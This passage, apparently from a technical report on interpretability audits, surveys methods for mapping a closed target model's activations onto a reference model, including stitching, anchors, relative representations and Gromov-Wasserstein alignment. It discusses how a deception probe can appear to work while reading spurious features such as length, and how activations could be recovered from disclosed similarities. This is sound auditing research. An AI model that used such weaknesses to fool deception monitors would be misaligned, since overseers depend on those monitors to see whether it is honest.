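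This could give an auditor a convincing but useless deception detector. Suppose the auditor trains a stitch until the reference model's deception probe gives the right answers on labelled transcripts from the target. If the lies in those transcripts are longer than the honest answers, the stitch can map length onto the direction the probe reads. The probe would then score well even if the target had no representation of honesty.

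Direct matching makes this less likely, because the stitch has to reproduce the whole activation and is fitted without the labels. But if every lie in the fitting texts is long and every honest answer is short, regression can still use length to predict the reference's honesty direction. The auditor therefore needs some short lies and long honest answers among the texts.

The paired inputs also have to really correspond to each other. In another experiment, Smith and colleagues took one network that compresses pictures of clothes and another that compresses pictures of digits. They paired clothes with digits by finding the assignment that brought their vectors closest together, then fitted a stitch to those pairs by direct matching. The hybrid turned pictures of clothes into digit-like images, even though the correspondence between them was an artifact of the pairing procedure.

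Researchers have since proposed stricter tests. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that two representations are functionally similar only if good stitches exist in both directions. An auditor who only wants to read known concepts needs only one good map, from the target to the reference, but steering also requires a map back. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes misleading stitches to *invariances*, the differences between inputs that a model ignores, and adds a backward check on which inputs could have produced the stitched activations. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a network with random weights as a control. If that works nearly as well, the performance comes from training the stitch rather than from what the original network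 learned.

### Stitches within a model family

Chen and colleagues used direct matching and trained two affine maps together, one from a smaller model to a larger one (T↑) and one back (T↓). If a and b are the small and large models' activations on the same token, the training loss is the sum of four terms, each averaged over the entries of the activation:

‖T↑(a) − b‖² + ‖T↓(b) − a‖² + ‖T↓(T↑(a)) − a‖² + ‖T↑(T↓(b)) − b‖²

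The first two terms match the activations, and the last two push each map to undo the other. The researchers used next-token prediction only as a test, because training on it would have meant running the rest of each model at every training step. They stitched the models into hybrids and measured the next-token loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Lower loss is better. The percentages compare each hybrid with the receiving model alone.

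| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9%) |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8%) |

Gemma's 39% increase is a rise of 0.92 in loss, which means the hybrid typically gives the correct next token about 40% of the probability that the 9-billion-parameter model does. The hybrid also does much worse than the 2-billion-parameter model alone, so the stitch lost or distorted information that the small model had. The GPT-2 hybrid does nearly as well as the small GPT-2 model.

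An auditor's target will often be larger than the reference model, in which case the last column matters more. Sending the large Gemma's activations into the small one raised the loss by 8%, a much better result. But next-token loss is an average over ordinary text, so a map could fail to preserve a rarely used concept, such as an intention to deceive, while barely changing the loss.

Round trips from the small model to the large one and back looked even better, raising the loss by less than 1% in all three families. This is weak evidence that the maps are right, because training directly rewarded accurate round trips. Any invertible map followed by its inverse also gives a perfect round trip, even if it matches the wrong concepts.

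Chen and colleagues estimate that, once they had stored the activations, training a stitch for the Pythia pair took about an eightieth of the computation needed to train an SAE on the larger model. Both models in each pair came from the same family and used the same tokenizer, which made conditions favourable. A closed target may share neither with any open model.

### Stitches between model families

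Gorbett and Jana used ridge regression to fit maps between the final hidden states of models from different families. They passed the final states of Qwen2.5-7B through a map and then through the last step of Llama-3-8B, which turns a hidden state into logits. This hybrid answered 68 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 70 for Qwen and 58 for Llama. The reverse hybrid, from Llama to Qwen, answered 48 correctly. Since the sending model had already computed its answer, the test mainly shows that the map preserved the choice between four letters.

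Writing whole replies was harder. Among 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, success depended heavily on how similarly the two models split text into tokens. Pairs that wrote good text matched on at least 67% of tokens, while pairs that failed matched on at most 24%. So an auditor who has only full logits, which reveal the final hidden state up to a linear map, should probably choose a reference model whose tokenizer resembles the target's.

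Gorbett and Jana also report that linear alignment works only in the last one or two layers. Hybrids that used layers a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through got no questions right. If this held generally, auditors could not use stitches to read the middle layers, where many interpretability tools work. But they seem to have sent the mapped middle-layer activations straight to the receiving model's last step, skipping its remaining layers. That step normally receives only final-layer activations, so it might fail on the model's own middle-layer activations too. Chen and colleagues let the remaining layers run and got working hybrids from the middle of GPT-2.

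The broadest test of maps between language models is MATCHA, the method of Sudakov and colleagues. They fitted maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. MATCHA learns which layers correspond at the same time as it learns how to translate between them:

1. It computes a table of weights that gives, for each layer of the receiving model, the contribution of every layer of the sending model. The weights in each row add up to 1, and they can change from one prompt to the next.
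2. It averages the sending model's activations with those weights.
3. It converts the result to the receiving model's space with one linear map, followed by a small neural network that makes corrections. All layers share these.

Sudakov and colleagues also rescaled each layer before fitting, so that layers with large activations wouldn't dominate the training.

The maps were tested on 300 new prompts and scored by R@1, the share of prompts for which the mapped activation is closer to the receiving model's activation on the same prompt than to that model's activation on any other prompt. Random guessing would score about 0.003.

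| Method | Equal depth | Deeper into shallower | Shallower into deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Same translation, layers matched by relative depth | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Separate linear regression for each layer | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Sudakov and colleagues say these groups compare models by size, but they sorted the models by number of layers. So Qwen2.5-3B, with 36 layers, counts as bigger than Llama-3.1-8B, with 32.

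The separate regressions may have done badly because they had too little data. Each had to estimate millions of parameters from about 1,000 prompts, whereas MATCHA's shared map gets an example from every layer of every prompt. A method that matches individual coordinates of the two models scored only 0.03 to 0.04, as one would expect if the models use different axes.

The bands of neighbouring layers mentioned earlier come from MATCHA's weights, and they agree with Shah and Khosla's findings. When Sudakov and colleagues kept only the strongest layer in each band, every retrieval score fell. Weights that varied with the prompt also outperformed fixed weights. MATCHA's advantage over matching by relative depth was largest between models from different families. Pairs that included Gemma scored lowest.

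An R@1 above 0.8 shows that a map between unrelated models can preserve a lot from only about 1,000 prompts. But the prompts covered very different subjects, from factual questions to creative writing, so a map could separate most of them by topic and still lose the difference between a true statement and a false one on the same topic.

Sudakov and colleagues say that MATCHA needs a model's hidden states, so it works only on open models or when the provider of a closed model runs it. A provider could also give an outside auditor the hidden states, but the auditor would need them from many layers because a single layer isn't enough to form the band.

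## Aligning with a few known correspondences: anchors and relative representations

Sometimes an auditor can match activations between the two models for only a few dozen or a few hundred inputs, for example because the developer limits the number of prompts. An input for which the auditor has activations from both models is called an *anchor*, because it can serve as a shared reference point for other inputs.

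An auditor limited to a few prompts can still get many anchors if the developer returns the activation at every token. For example, 200 prompts of 1,000 tokens each give up to 200,000 pairs. Tokens from one text vary less than tokens from many texts, but this is still a lot of data for a regression. Anchors are scarce mainly when the developer returns only one activation per prompt.

### Describing activations by their similarity to anchors

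Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, proposed a way to compare models without fitting a map. It has three steps:

1. Choose k anchors and compute their activations in both models.
2. In each model, describe every other input by the cosine similarities between its activation and that model's anchors, always in the same order.
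3. Compare these lists of k numbers across the models.

The cosine similarity of an activation h and an anchor a is h·a / (‖h‖‖a‖), the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. An input's *relative representation* is the list of cosine similarities between its activation and each anchor.

Suppose the anchors are at (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model, and some input is at (0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so the input's similarities to the anchors are the dot products, 0.6 and 0.8. The table shows how various differences between the two models' spaces affect this list.

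| Difference in the second model | Anchors | Input | Relative representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | (0, 1), (−1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| First axis stretched to double | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (1.2, 0.8) | (0.83, 0.55) |
| Shift by (10, 10) | (11, 10), (10, 11) | (10.6, 10.8) | (0.998, 0.999) |

The rotation changes every coordinate but none of the angles, so the list stays the same. Reflecting the whole space or enlarging it evenly wouldn't change the list either. Stretching one axis changes the angles, so the input now seems closer to the first anchor than to the second. The shift makes all the vectors point in nearly the same direction, but the auditor can undo it by subtracting each model's average activation. The method therefore assumes that, after this correction, the two models differ only in ways that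 preserve angles.

The auditor's tools also have to work on similarities instead of activations. The auditor controls the reference model, so they can train a new probe on its relative representations and apply it to the target's. They can also convert an existing linear probe if its direction w is a weighted sum of the anchors' directions, with weights v₁ to v_k. The probe's score on an activation h is then ‖h‖(v₁r₁ + … + v_kr_k), where r₁ to r_k are h's similarities to the anchors, and the auditor can apply the same weights to the target's similarities.

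### How well relative representations work

The original experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. Moschella and colleagues first compared FastText and Word2Vec, two older systems that give each English word a single fixed vector. They used 300 random words as anchors and tried to match about 20,000 words between the systems. They scored the matches by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the correct word's rank, which is 1 if the correct word always comes first. The MRR was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other, compared with 0 for the raw vectors.

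They then trained text classifiers on one small transformer and applied them to others. A classifier that sorted questions by type scored 88 out of 100 on the transformer it was trained for and 76 on the others. Without relative representations, it scored 21 on the others. A classifier that sorted reviews into positive and negative scored 85 on its original transformer and 72 on the others.

The anchors can even be translations. With translated reviews as anchors, a review classifier trained on an English model scored 90 on English reviews, 83 on Spanish reviews processed by a Spanish model, and 66 on Japanese reviews processed by a Japanese model. When the anchors were translated Wikipedia sentences instead, the Spanish score fell to 79 and the Japanese score hardly changed. The anchors don't have to resemble the texts under study, but it can help if they do.

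The number of anchors matters because similarities to k anchors describe only the part of an activation that lies in the space the anchors span. Capturing all of an activation with 4,096 dimensions takes at least 4,096 anchors, none of them a weighted sum of the others. When Moschella and colleagues tested a fixed image model, accuracy rose steadily with the number of anchors. They also trained classifiers on four image models and applied each to the other three. Scores fell most for the classifier trained on the model that had more dimensions than there were anchors, from 80 on that model to between 53 and 60 on the others.

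The anchors also need to be spread out. Suppose two anchors in a plane are the almost parallel vectors (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.14). To find an input's second coordinate, the auditor subtracts 0.99 times the first similarity from the second and divides by 0.14. An error of 0.01 in the second similarity becomes an error of 0.07 in the coordinate.

In the word test, choosing anchor words far apart from one another barely helped, because random anchors were already spread out enough. But taking anchors from the 1,000 most frequent words, after leaving out the most common ones, lowered the MRR from 0.94 to 0.84 in one direction. In a similar test on two image models, choosing anchors far apart raised the MRR from about 0.28 to 0.38. An auditor could likewise choose prompts whose activations in the reference model are far apart.

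The image test also shows that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee a correct match. The two models' lists for the same image had an average cosine similarity of 0.97, but the low MRR means that the lists for other images were often even closer.

### Fitting a map to the anchors

Anchors are paired data, so an auditor who has their activations can also fit a map to them directly. In the stretched-axis example, the two anchors determine the linear map that halves the first coordinate. That map sends the input from (1.2, 0.8) back to (0.6, 0.8), which relative representations couldn't do.

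Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, compared the two approaches on small image and text models. They used about as many anchors as the models had dimensions, rescaled each coordinate, and then fitted the rotation by Procrustes. The table gives the average scores of classifiers trained on one model and applied to another.

| Task | Classifier on its own model | Relative representations | Rotation fitted to anchors | Affine map fitted to anchors |
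|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, 10 kinds | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Objects, 100 kinds | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Types of question | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| News topics | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Fitting a map did better than relative representations on every task, and it let the researchers reuse classifiers built for ordinary activations. The gap may be smaller in practice, since relative representations scored much higher on classifying types of question (76 out of 100) in the original experiments, which covered fewer models. Even so, an auditor who can see the anchors' activations should probably fit a map. However, *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) found that affine maps fitted to anchors worked poorly between models of 3D shapes and models of text.

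Another way to deal with stretching is to replace cosine similarity with a distance that stretching doesn't affect. Moschella and colleagues suggested *geodesic* distances, which follow the curved surface on which the activations lie. Syrota and colleagues developed a version for unpaired alignment that measures the length of a path by how much the data changes along it, rather than by how far the activations move. Under their assumptions, any two models of the same data give the same distance between any two inputs, even if one model's space is a bent version of the other's.

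This would be hard to apply in an audit. To measure such a path, the auditor needs the model's derivatives as well as its activations. The theory also treats inputs as points in a continuous space, which suits images better than text. Syrota and colleagues tested their method on models of images and of single cells.

### Growing a few anchors into many

If the auditor has only a handful of anchors but many other activations from both models, they can try to find more. Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping Parallel Anchors for Relative Representations*, grew 15 known anchors into 300. They took the same two sets of word vectors, shuffled them, and proceeded as follows:

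1. Choose 285 more anchors in one set, and start with random vectors as guesses for their counterparts in the other.
2. Compute relative representations in both sets and match the words whose lists are most alike.
3. Adjust the guesses so that the matched lists agree better, then return to step 2.
4. After 250 rounds, replace each guess with the nearest real word vector.

The MRR was between 0.11 and 0.15 with only the 15 original anchors and 0.99 with the 300 grown anchors, slightly better than with 300 true ones. The grown anchors may do better than the true ones because the procedure selects anchors that make the lists agree, while random true anchors include words that the two systems represent differently.

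But this test was easy in one way: both sets contained the same words, so a perfect matching existed. An auditor with stored activations from unknown conversations couldn't count on that. When Cannistraci and colleagues applied the method to separate collections of English and Spanish reviews, it raised classification scores from 0.41–0.44 to 0.46–0.48, while a full set of known anchors gave about 0.50. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that grown anchors for image models did much better than the original few but at best equalled true ones. It suggests that the images may form weaker clusters or their representations may have rotational symmetries, and it leaves open which kinds of geometry allow the method to work.

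### What a few pairs add to unpaired methods

A single known pair can be enough to choose between matchings that fit the distances equally well. In the earlier example of four reviews, the auditor couldn't rule out a matching that swapped praise with complaints. Knowing which activation in the target belongs to the formal praise would let them rule it out.

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, measured how much known pairs help in practice. Their method, GeoWarP, can align two models without any pairs by matching clusters and then refining a rotation. If pairs are available, they help decide which clusters correspond. During refinement, the known pairs get the same total weight as the pairs the method has guessed.

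The researchers tested GeoWarP and seven other methods by aligning an image model, DINOv2, with a language model, Qwen3-8B, using photographs, captions of other photographs, and up to 1,000 matching pairs. They measured error as the average share of candidates that were closer to the mapped vector than the correct one was, which is 0.5 for random guessing. With up to 20 pairs, GeoWarP's error was 14 to 28 times lower than that of the best other method. The advantage shrank to 5.4 times at 50 pairs and 3.2 times at 100. At 1,000 pairs, a rotation fitted to the pairs alone did almost as well as GeoWarP.

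In another test, they mapped captions encoded by a different language model, MPNet, into DINOv2's space and generated pictures from the results. A second system then answered questions about each caption using the generated picture. The table shows the percentage it got right. With real photographs, it got 87% right.

| Known pairs | GeoWarP | Linear map fitted to the pairs alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.9 | 24.5 |
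| 1 | 62.2 | 25.5 |
| 10 | 66.5 | 36.2 |
| 100 | 68.6 | 52.9 |

The first ten pairs helped GeoWarP more than the next ninety. They helped even more with Contriever, a language model that was harder to align, raising the score from 43.5% to 62.6%.

Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *SOTAlign*, report a less optimistic result for very small numbers of pairs. Their method first fits a linear map to the pairs, then uses it as a rough guide while training a more flexible map on a million unpaired images and a million unpaired texts. The test measured how often the nearest candidate was the correct one. With 100 pairs, both SOTAlign and a method trained on the pairs alone failed. SOTAlign gained most between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, and overall it needed about a quarter as many pairs as the other method to match it.

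The two results are compatible because the tests require different levels of precision. Schnaus and colleagues had about 40,000 candidates, so even a very low error of 0.01 on their measure would mean that about 400 wrong candidates were, on average, closer than the correct one. A method with that error might reliably distinguish a beach from a kitchen but rarely identify the correct beach.

Unpaired data plus a few dozen pairs may therefore give a map that looks good on average but is too coarse for finding deception. But two language models are probably easier to align than an image model and a language model, as MATCHA's good results from about 1,000 prompts suggest.

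The unpaired data should also resemble the pairs. Roschmann and colleagues found that unpaired images and texts helped more when they were closer to the paired ones (the correlation between distance and performance was −0.76). If an auditor wants to use stored activations from real conversations, the prompts for the known pairs should look like real conversations.

### Could a provider disclose only the similarities?

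A developer that doesn't want to release activations might offer relative representations instead. It would agree on a list of anchor texts with the auditor, then return only each input's similarities to those anchors. The auditor would compute the same list of similarities in the reference model and apply probes to it. This seems to keep the activations secret, since the auditor never sees them.

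With enough anchors, though, the auditor can reconstruct them almost completely. In the first example above, the similarities, 0.6 and 0.8, were the activation itself, because the anchors were at right angles and everything had length 1. The general case takes a little more work. Let d be the target's width, let the rows of A be the anchors' activations scaled to length 1, and let r be the list of similarities for an activation h:

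r = Ah / ‖h‖

The auditor doesn't know A, but can submit each anchor as an ordinary input. This gives the similarities between all pairs of anchors, which form the matrix G = AAᵀ. The auditor factors G into BBᵀ, where B has d columns. Any two such factors of the same matrix differ only by a rotation or reflection Q, so B = AQ. If the anchors span all d dimensions, the auditor can then compute

(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀr = Qᵀh / ‖h‖

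This is the activation's direction, up to a rotation or reflection Q that is the same for every input. If the developer also gives the lengths ‖h‖, the auditor has the whole activation up to Q. The auditor also learns the width d from the rank of G.

Refusing to return the similarities between anchors wouldn't help much. The lists of similarities for ordinary inputs already determine the directions up to an unknown linear map, as logits do for the final hidden state. Because every direction has length 1, each input gives one equation about that map, and about d²/2 varied inputs determine it up to a rotation, where d is the model's width. For a width of 4,096, that is 8.4 million activations, or every token in about 4,200 texts of 2,000 tokens each.

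The remaining rotation doesn't hinder the auditor, because regression absorbs it, but it also does little to protect the developer. Someone could imitate the model by training a copy to reproduce the similarities, without needing the original axes. Unpaired methods like the one Jha and colleagues used to infer facts about private texts rely on distances, which the rotation preserves. Disclosing the lengths and the similarities to enough anchors is equivalent to releasing the activations after one secret rotation, and releasing the rotated activations would be simpler. Neither disclosure reveals the model's weights or lets the auditor steer the model.

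A developer could reveal less about the model by using fewer anchors than the model has dimensions, or by adding noise to the similarities. With 300 anchors and a width of 4,096, the auditor would see at most 300 dimensions of each activation. But the missing dimensions might include the one a deception probe needs. If the developer chooses anchor texts that don't involve deception, the similarities could omit what the auditor is looking for, even if the developer computes them all honestly.

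## Aligning with no known correspondences: Gromov-Wasserstein transport

An auditor with no known pairs can still measure the distances between activations within each model. *Gromov-Wasserstein transport* looks for the matching between the two models' activations that best preserves those distances. *Gromov–Wasserstein Distances and the Metric Approach to Object Matching* (Mémoli, 2011) introduced it as a way to compare objects, each represented as a set of points with distances and weights.

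### The objective

Suppose the auditor has n activations from the target and m from the reference. A *coupling* is a table η with a row for each target activation and a column for each reference activation. The entry ηᵢⱼ is the weight that pairs target activation i with reference activation j. If all activations count equally, each row sums to 1/n and each column to 1/m. A one-to-one matching is a coupling with a single non-zero entry in each row and column, but a coupling can also split an activation's weight among several partners.

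Let Cᵢₖ be the distance between target activations i and k, and Dⱼₗ the distance between reference activations j and l. The auditor looks for the coupling that minimizes

J(η) = Σ (Cᵢₖ − Dⱼₗ)² ηᵢⱼ ηₖₗ, summed over all i, j, k and l.

Each term takes two pairings, i with j and k with l, and compares the distance between i and k with the distance between j and l. J is zero only if the coupling preserves every distance. The formula contains no coordinates, so rotating either model does not change J, and the two models can have different widths.

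### An example with three points

Suppose the auditor has activations a, b and c from the target and A, B and C from the reference. The same input produced a and A, another produced b and B, and a third produced c and C, but the auditor doesn't know this. In both models, the first two are 3 apart, the last two are 4 apart, and the first and third are 5 apart. There are six one-to-one matchings, each with entries of 1/3:

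| Partners of a, b and c | ab = 3 becomes | bc = 4 becomes | ac = 5 becomes | Cost J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (correct) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4/9 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4/9 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12/9 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12/9 |
| A, C, B | 5 | 4 | 3 | 16/9 |

The second row swaps the two points that are 3 apart, which changes two distances by 1 each. The sum counts each distance twice, once in each direction, and each term has weight 1/3 × 1/3, so the cost is 4 × 1/9 = 4/9. Only the correct matching has zero cost.

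Now suppose that ab and ac are both 5 and bc is 6, and that the reference has the same distances. Swapping b and c leaves all three distances unchanged, so two matchings preserve them exactly and the auditor can't tell which is correct. The parallelogram of four reviews had the same problem.

### How the solver works

Trying every matching is hopeless, since even 20 points have more than 10¹⁸ of them. The standard solver, which *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms* (2026) traces to two papers from 2016, improves a coupling step by step:

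1. Start with the coupling that pairs every target activation equally with every reference activation.
2. Use the current coupling to give each possible pairing a cost, Mᵢⱼ = Σ (Cᵢₖ − Dⱼₗ)² ηₖₗ, summed over k and l. The cost is low if i's distances to the other target activations agree with j's distances to their current partners.
3. Find the coupling that minimizes Σ Mᵢⱼηᵢⱼ − εH(η). H is the entropy, which is higher the more evenly the coupling spreads its weight, and ε is a positive number that the auditor chooses.
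4. Return to step 2 with the new coupling, and stop when it hardly changes.

The entropy term makes step 3 fast. The solution has the form ηᵢⱼ = aᵢ e^(−Mᵢⱼ/ε) bⱼ, so the solver only has to find the scaling factors aᵢ and bⱼ. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds them by rescaling the rows to have the right sums, then the columns, and repeating until both sets of sums are right.

In the first round, every activation has the same partners, so the costs effectively compare only average distances. With distances of 3, 4 and 5, the averages (counting each point's zero distance to itself) are 2.67 for a, 2.33 for b and 3 for c. Because these averages all differ, the solver favours the correct matching from the start when ε is small.

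A larger ε makes the problem easier to solve but blurs the coupling. *Averaged Mirror Descent and Dual Gradient Methods* (Marks, Rioux and Passeggeri, 2026) notes that the entropy-regularized problem is generally non-convex unless ε is large, and that practitioners keep ε small to stay close to the original problem.

### Why it can stop at a wrong answer

Suppose the solver starts instead from the matching that swaps a and b, which costs 4/9. Step 2 computes every cost from these partners, two of which are wrong, so keeping the swap comes to 4/9 and switching to the correct matching comes to 38/9. With a small ε, the solver therefore keeps the swap. The swap is a *local optimum*, meaning that every small change makes it worse even though a better matching exists further away.

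The case with two perfect matchings shows that J isn't convex. J is 0 at both matchings but 8 at the coupling halfway between them, which splits b and c evenly between B and C. A convex function can't be higher halfway between two points than at both of them. From the usual starting point, the solver would never break the tie between the matchings in exact arithmetic, because b and c have the same distances to everything else. With a small ε, it would settle close to the halfway coupling.

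*Note on computational complexity of the Gromov-Wasserstein distance* (Kravtsova, 2024) proves that the problem is non-convex for any two finite sets of points. Many papers also call it NP-hard because it belongs to larger classes of problems that are NP-hard. *Graph Distortion Distances, Gromov-Hausdorff and the Hardness of Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026) points out that this argument is invalid, since a hard class can contain easy problems. *A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices* (2026) has since proved that the version with squared differences is NP-hard, and credits a more general proof to independent work. So unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can find the best coupling in every case, although many individual cases may be easy.

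The standard solver can also fail to converge. In an example studied by Marks and colleagues, it alternated forever between two couplings, but only with a small ε and an unusual measure, the sixth power of the straight-line distance. They prove that averaging each new coupling with the previous one, with a small enough step, makes the solver converge for any distances. However, the proof only guarantees convergence to a *stationary point*, where further updates leave the coupling unchanged, and this may not be the best coupling.

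### How the cost grows

Computing the costs in step 2 directly takes about n²m² operations. With squared differences, the solver can rearrange the sum and needs only about n²m + nm². For 20,000 activations from each model, this cuts the operations per round from 1.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.6 × 10¹³, and each table of distances has 400 million entries. Doubling both samples still multiplies the work by eight.

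*Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms* describes several shortcuts. For example, if the distances are squared straight-line distances, the work per round falls to about nm times the width of the activations. For 20,000 activations of width 4,096, this would cut the work to about a tenth.

An auditor with millions of activations can match a sample of them and then fit a map to that matching. *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) does this with orthogonal Procrustes, using the coupling in place of known pairs. The auditor can then apply the resulting rotation to the remaining activations.

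### The first use on word embeddings

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted to translate words without a dictionary. They took word vectors for two languages, measured the cosine distances within each language, and matched the words using Gromov-Wasserstein transport. They used 20,000 words from each language, the most that would fit in a personal computer's memory. The table shows the percentage of test words for which the top candidate was a correct translation.

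| From English to | Gromov-Wasserstein | An earlier method without pairs | Rotation fitted to 5,000 known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.7 | 81.7 | 81.2 |
| French | 81.3 | 82.3 | 81.2 |
| German | 71.9 | 74.0 | 73.6 |
| Russian | 45.1 | 52.4 | 51.7 |

For Spanish and French, the method did about as well as one that used 5,000 known pairs. It took 37 minutes on average, compared with 957 minutes for the earlier method on the same computer. The method did worse on Russian, which is less closely related to English.

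The conditions were also favourable because all the word vectors came from large Wikipedias with similar content. On a harder set of vectors trained on less comparable texts, the method translated only 18.3% of words correctly from English to Finnish, while the best competing method scored 33.5%. Without rescaling the distances to a common range, the method's score fell to 6.8%. *Geometry-aware Domain Adaptation for Unsupervised Alignment of Word Embeddings* (2020) later reported better translations with a different unsupervised method.

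Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also found that translation accuracy rose as J fell during a run. This relationship doesn't always hold. If it did, it would be very useful to an auditor, who can compute J but not the accuracy.

### When the correct map is the only answer

Even a perfect solver couldn't identify the right map if a wrong one fitted the distances equally well. Syrota and colleagues showed that this can't happen when two conditions hold.

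One assumption is that the distance between any two inputs is the same in both models. Suppose the reference stretches the three-point example along the line from A to B, so that AB grows from 3 to 5, BC stays at 4, and AC becomes 6.4. The correct matching now costs 1.33, but the matching that swaps a and c costs only 0.88, so even a perfect solver would return the wrong answer.

The other condition is that the data have no symmetry, meaning no way to move some of the data points while preserving all distances and how common each kind of data is. If a symmetry exists, the auditor can apply it before the correct map and get a second map that fits just as well. Syrota and colleagues prove that, if the distances agree, the correct map is identifiable exactly when the data have no such symmetry.

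They illustrate this with data on a sphere. If the data are spread evenly, every rotation is a symmetry. If they cluster around one point, rotations about that point remain. A second, smaller cluster leaves only one reflection, and a third can remove that too, so exact symmetries are rare.

Some training methods make this kind of alignment harder. Contrastive training, which many embedding models use, pushes representations towards an even spread over a sphere. Syrota and colleagues point out that a perfectly even spread would make the correct map indistinguishable from any rotated version of it.

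### The same inputs or different ones

The problem is much easier if both models processed the same inputs and the auditor doesn't know their order. This could happen if a developer ran a known public dataset through the target and shuffled the results. If the distances agree across the two models, their distance tables contain the same numbers in a different order. In a random sample, these distances almost certainly all differ, so only one matching fits.

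Syrota and colleagues prove that the best coupling is then exactly the correct one, even if the underlying distribution is symmetric. A random sample from a symmetric distribution, such as an evenly covered sphere, is still irregular, just as three random points rarely form an isosceles triangle. In simulations, they recovered the correct rotation exactly, even for the sphere.

Neuroscientists have used Gromov-Wasserstein transport on a similar problem. *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations* reports that the method aligned responses to natural scenes between individual mice and between individual humans, without assuming which responses corresponded. Responses from the same visual area aligned well across individuals. Higher visual areas also aligned well with one another, but not with lower ones.

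Alignment is hard when the two samples contain different inputs. An auditor with stored activations from unknown conversations would have to compare them with the reference model's activations on other texts. No target activation has a true partner in the reference sample, so the auditor can at best match it with a similar one. Syrota and colleagues prove that the best coupling approaches the correct one as the samples grow, provided both samples come from the same distribution and the two conditions above hold. They don't say how fast, and the proof doesn't cover local optima.

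The requirement of a common distribution matters because the coupling's row and column sums are fixed. If 30% of the stored conversations are about code but only 10% of the auditor's texts are, the coupling has to match the surplus code conversations with texts about something else. *The Unbalanced Gromov Wasserstein Distance* notes that fixing the sums makes the method sensitive to outliers and often gives irregular matchings, and proposes versions that relax this constraint. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, found a similar problem when matching individual neurons, where forcing every neuron to have a partner made their method pick the wrong one of two simulated models.

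### A better starting point

Syrota and colleagues try to avoid local optima by first solving an easier, convex problem. For each point, they sort its distances to all the points in its own sample. They then look for the coupling that pairs points with similar sorted distances. This is a linear program, so any local optimum is also a global optimum.

In the three-point example, the lists are (0, 3, 5) for a, (0, 3, 4) for b and (0, 4, 5) for c. They all differ, so the program finds the correct matching. With distances 5, 5 and 6, b and c both have the list (0, 5, 6), so the tie remains.

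The lists discard information, since they omit which point lies at each distance. Two points can therefore have the same list even when the data have no symmetry. So Syrota and colleagues use the linear program only as a starting point for their method, Neural Gromov-Monge Alignment (NGMA):

1. Solve the linear program, with an entropy term to speed it up.
2. Gradually replace its objective with the Gromov-Wasserstein objective. The weight on the linear program falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.5 and finally 0, and each stage starts from the previous stage's coupling.
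3. Fit a rotation to the coupling, then train two small neural networks that start from it, one for each direction. The training rewards maps that preserve local distances, follow the coupling and undo each other.
4. Find the points that both maps pair with each other, and use those pairs to refit the maps up to three times.

The last step helps because the coupling often matches a point to the right region but the wrong partner within it. No step uses a known pair. The final stage of the solver is still non-convex, so the method can end at a wrong answer.

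### Results on images

Syrota and colleagues tested NGMA on models that compress an image into 16 or 32 numbers, then rebuild it. Training pushes these numbers towards a chosen distribution, called the prior. Some pairs of models shared a prior and others did not. The researchers aligned each pair using two samples with no images in common, then measured R@1 on 10,000 new images, or about 20,000 for faces.

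| Images | Priors | NGMA | Best other unpaired method | Rotation fitted to true pairs | NGMA's kind of map fitted to true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | Same | 0.967 | 0.941 | 0.955 | 0.998 |
| Digits (MNIST) | Different | 0.955 | 0.571 | 0.512 | 0.999 |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | Same | 0.719 | 0.710 | 0.782 | 0.997 |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | Different | 0.871 | 0.065 | 0.071 | 0.998 |
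| Faces (CelebA) | Same | 0.804 | 0.567 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Faces (CelebA) | Different | 0.818 | 0.757 | 0.990 | 0.996 |

The rows marked "same" are for a standard bell-shaped prior. GeoWarP, which fits a rotation, was the best of the other unpaired methods in all six rows.

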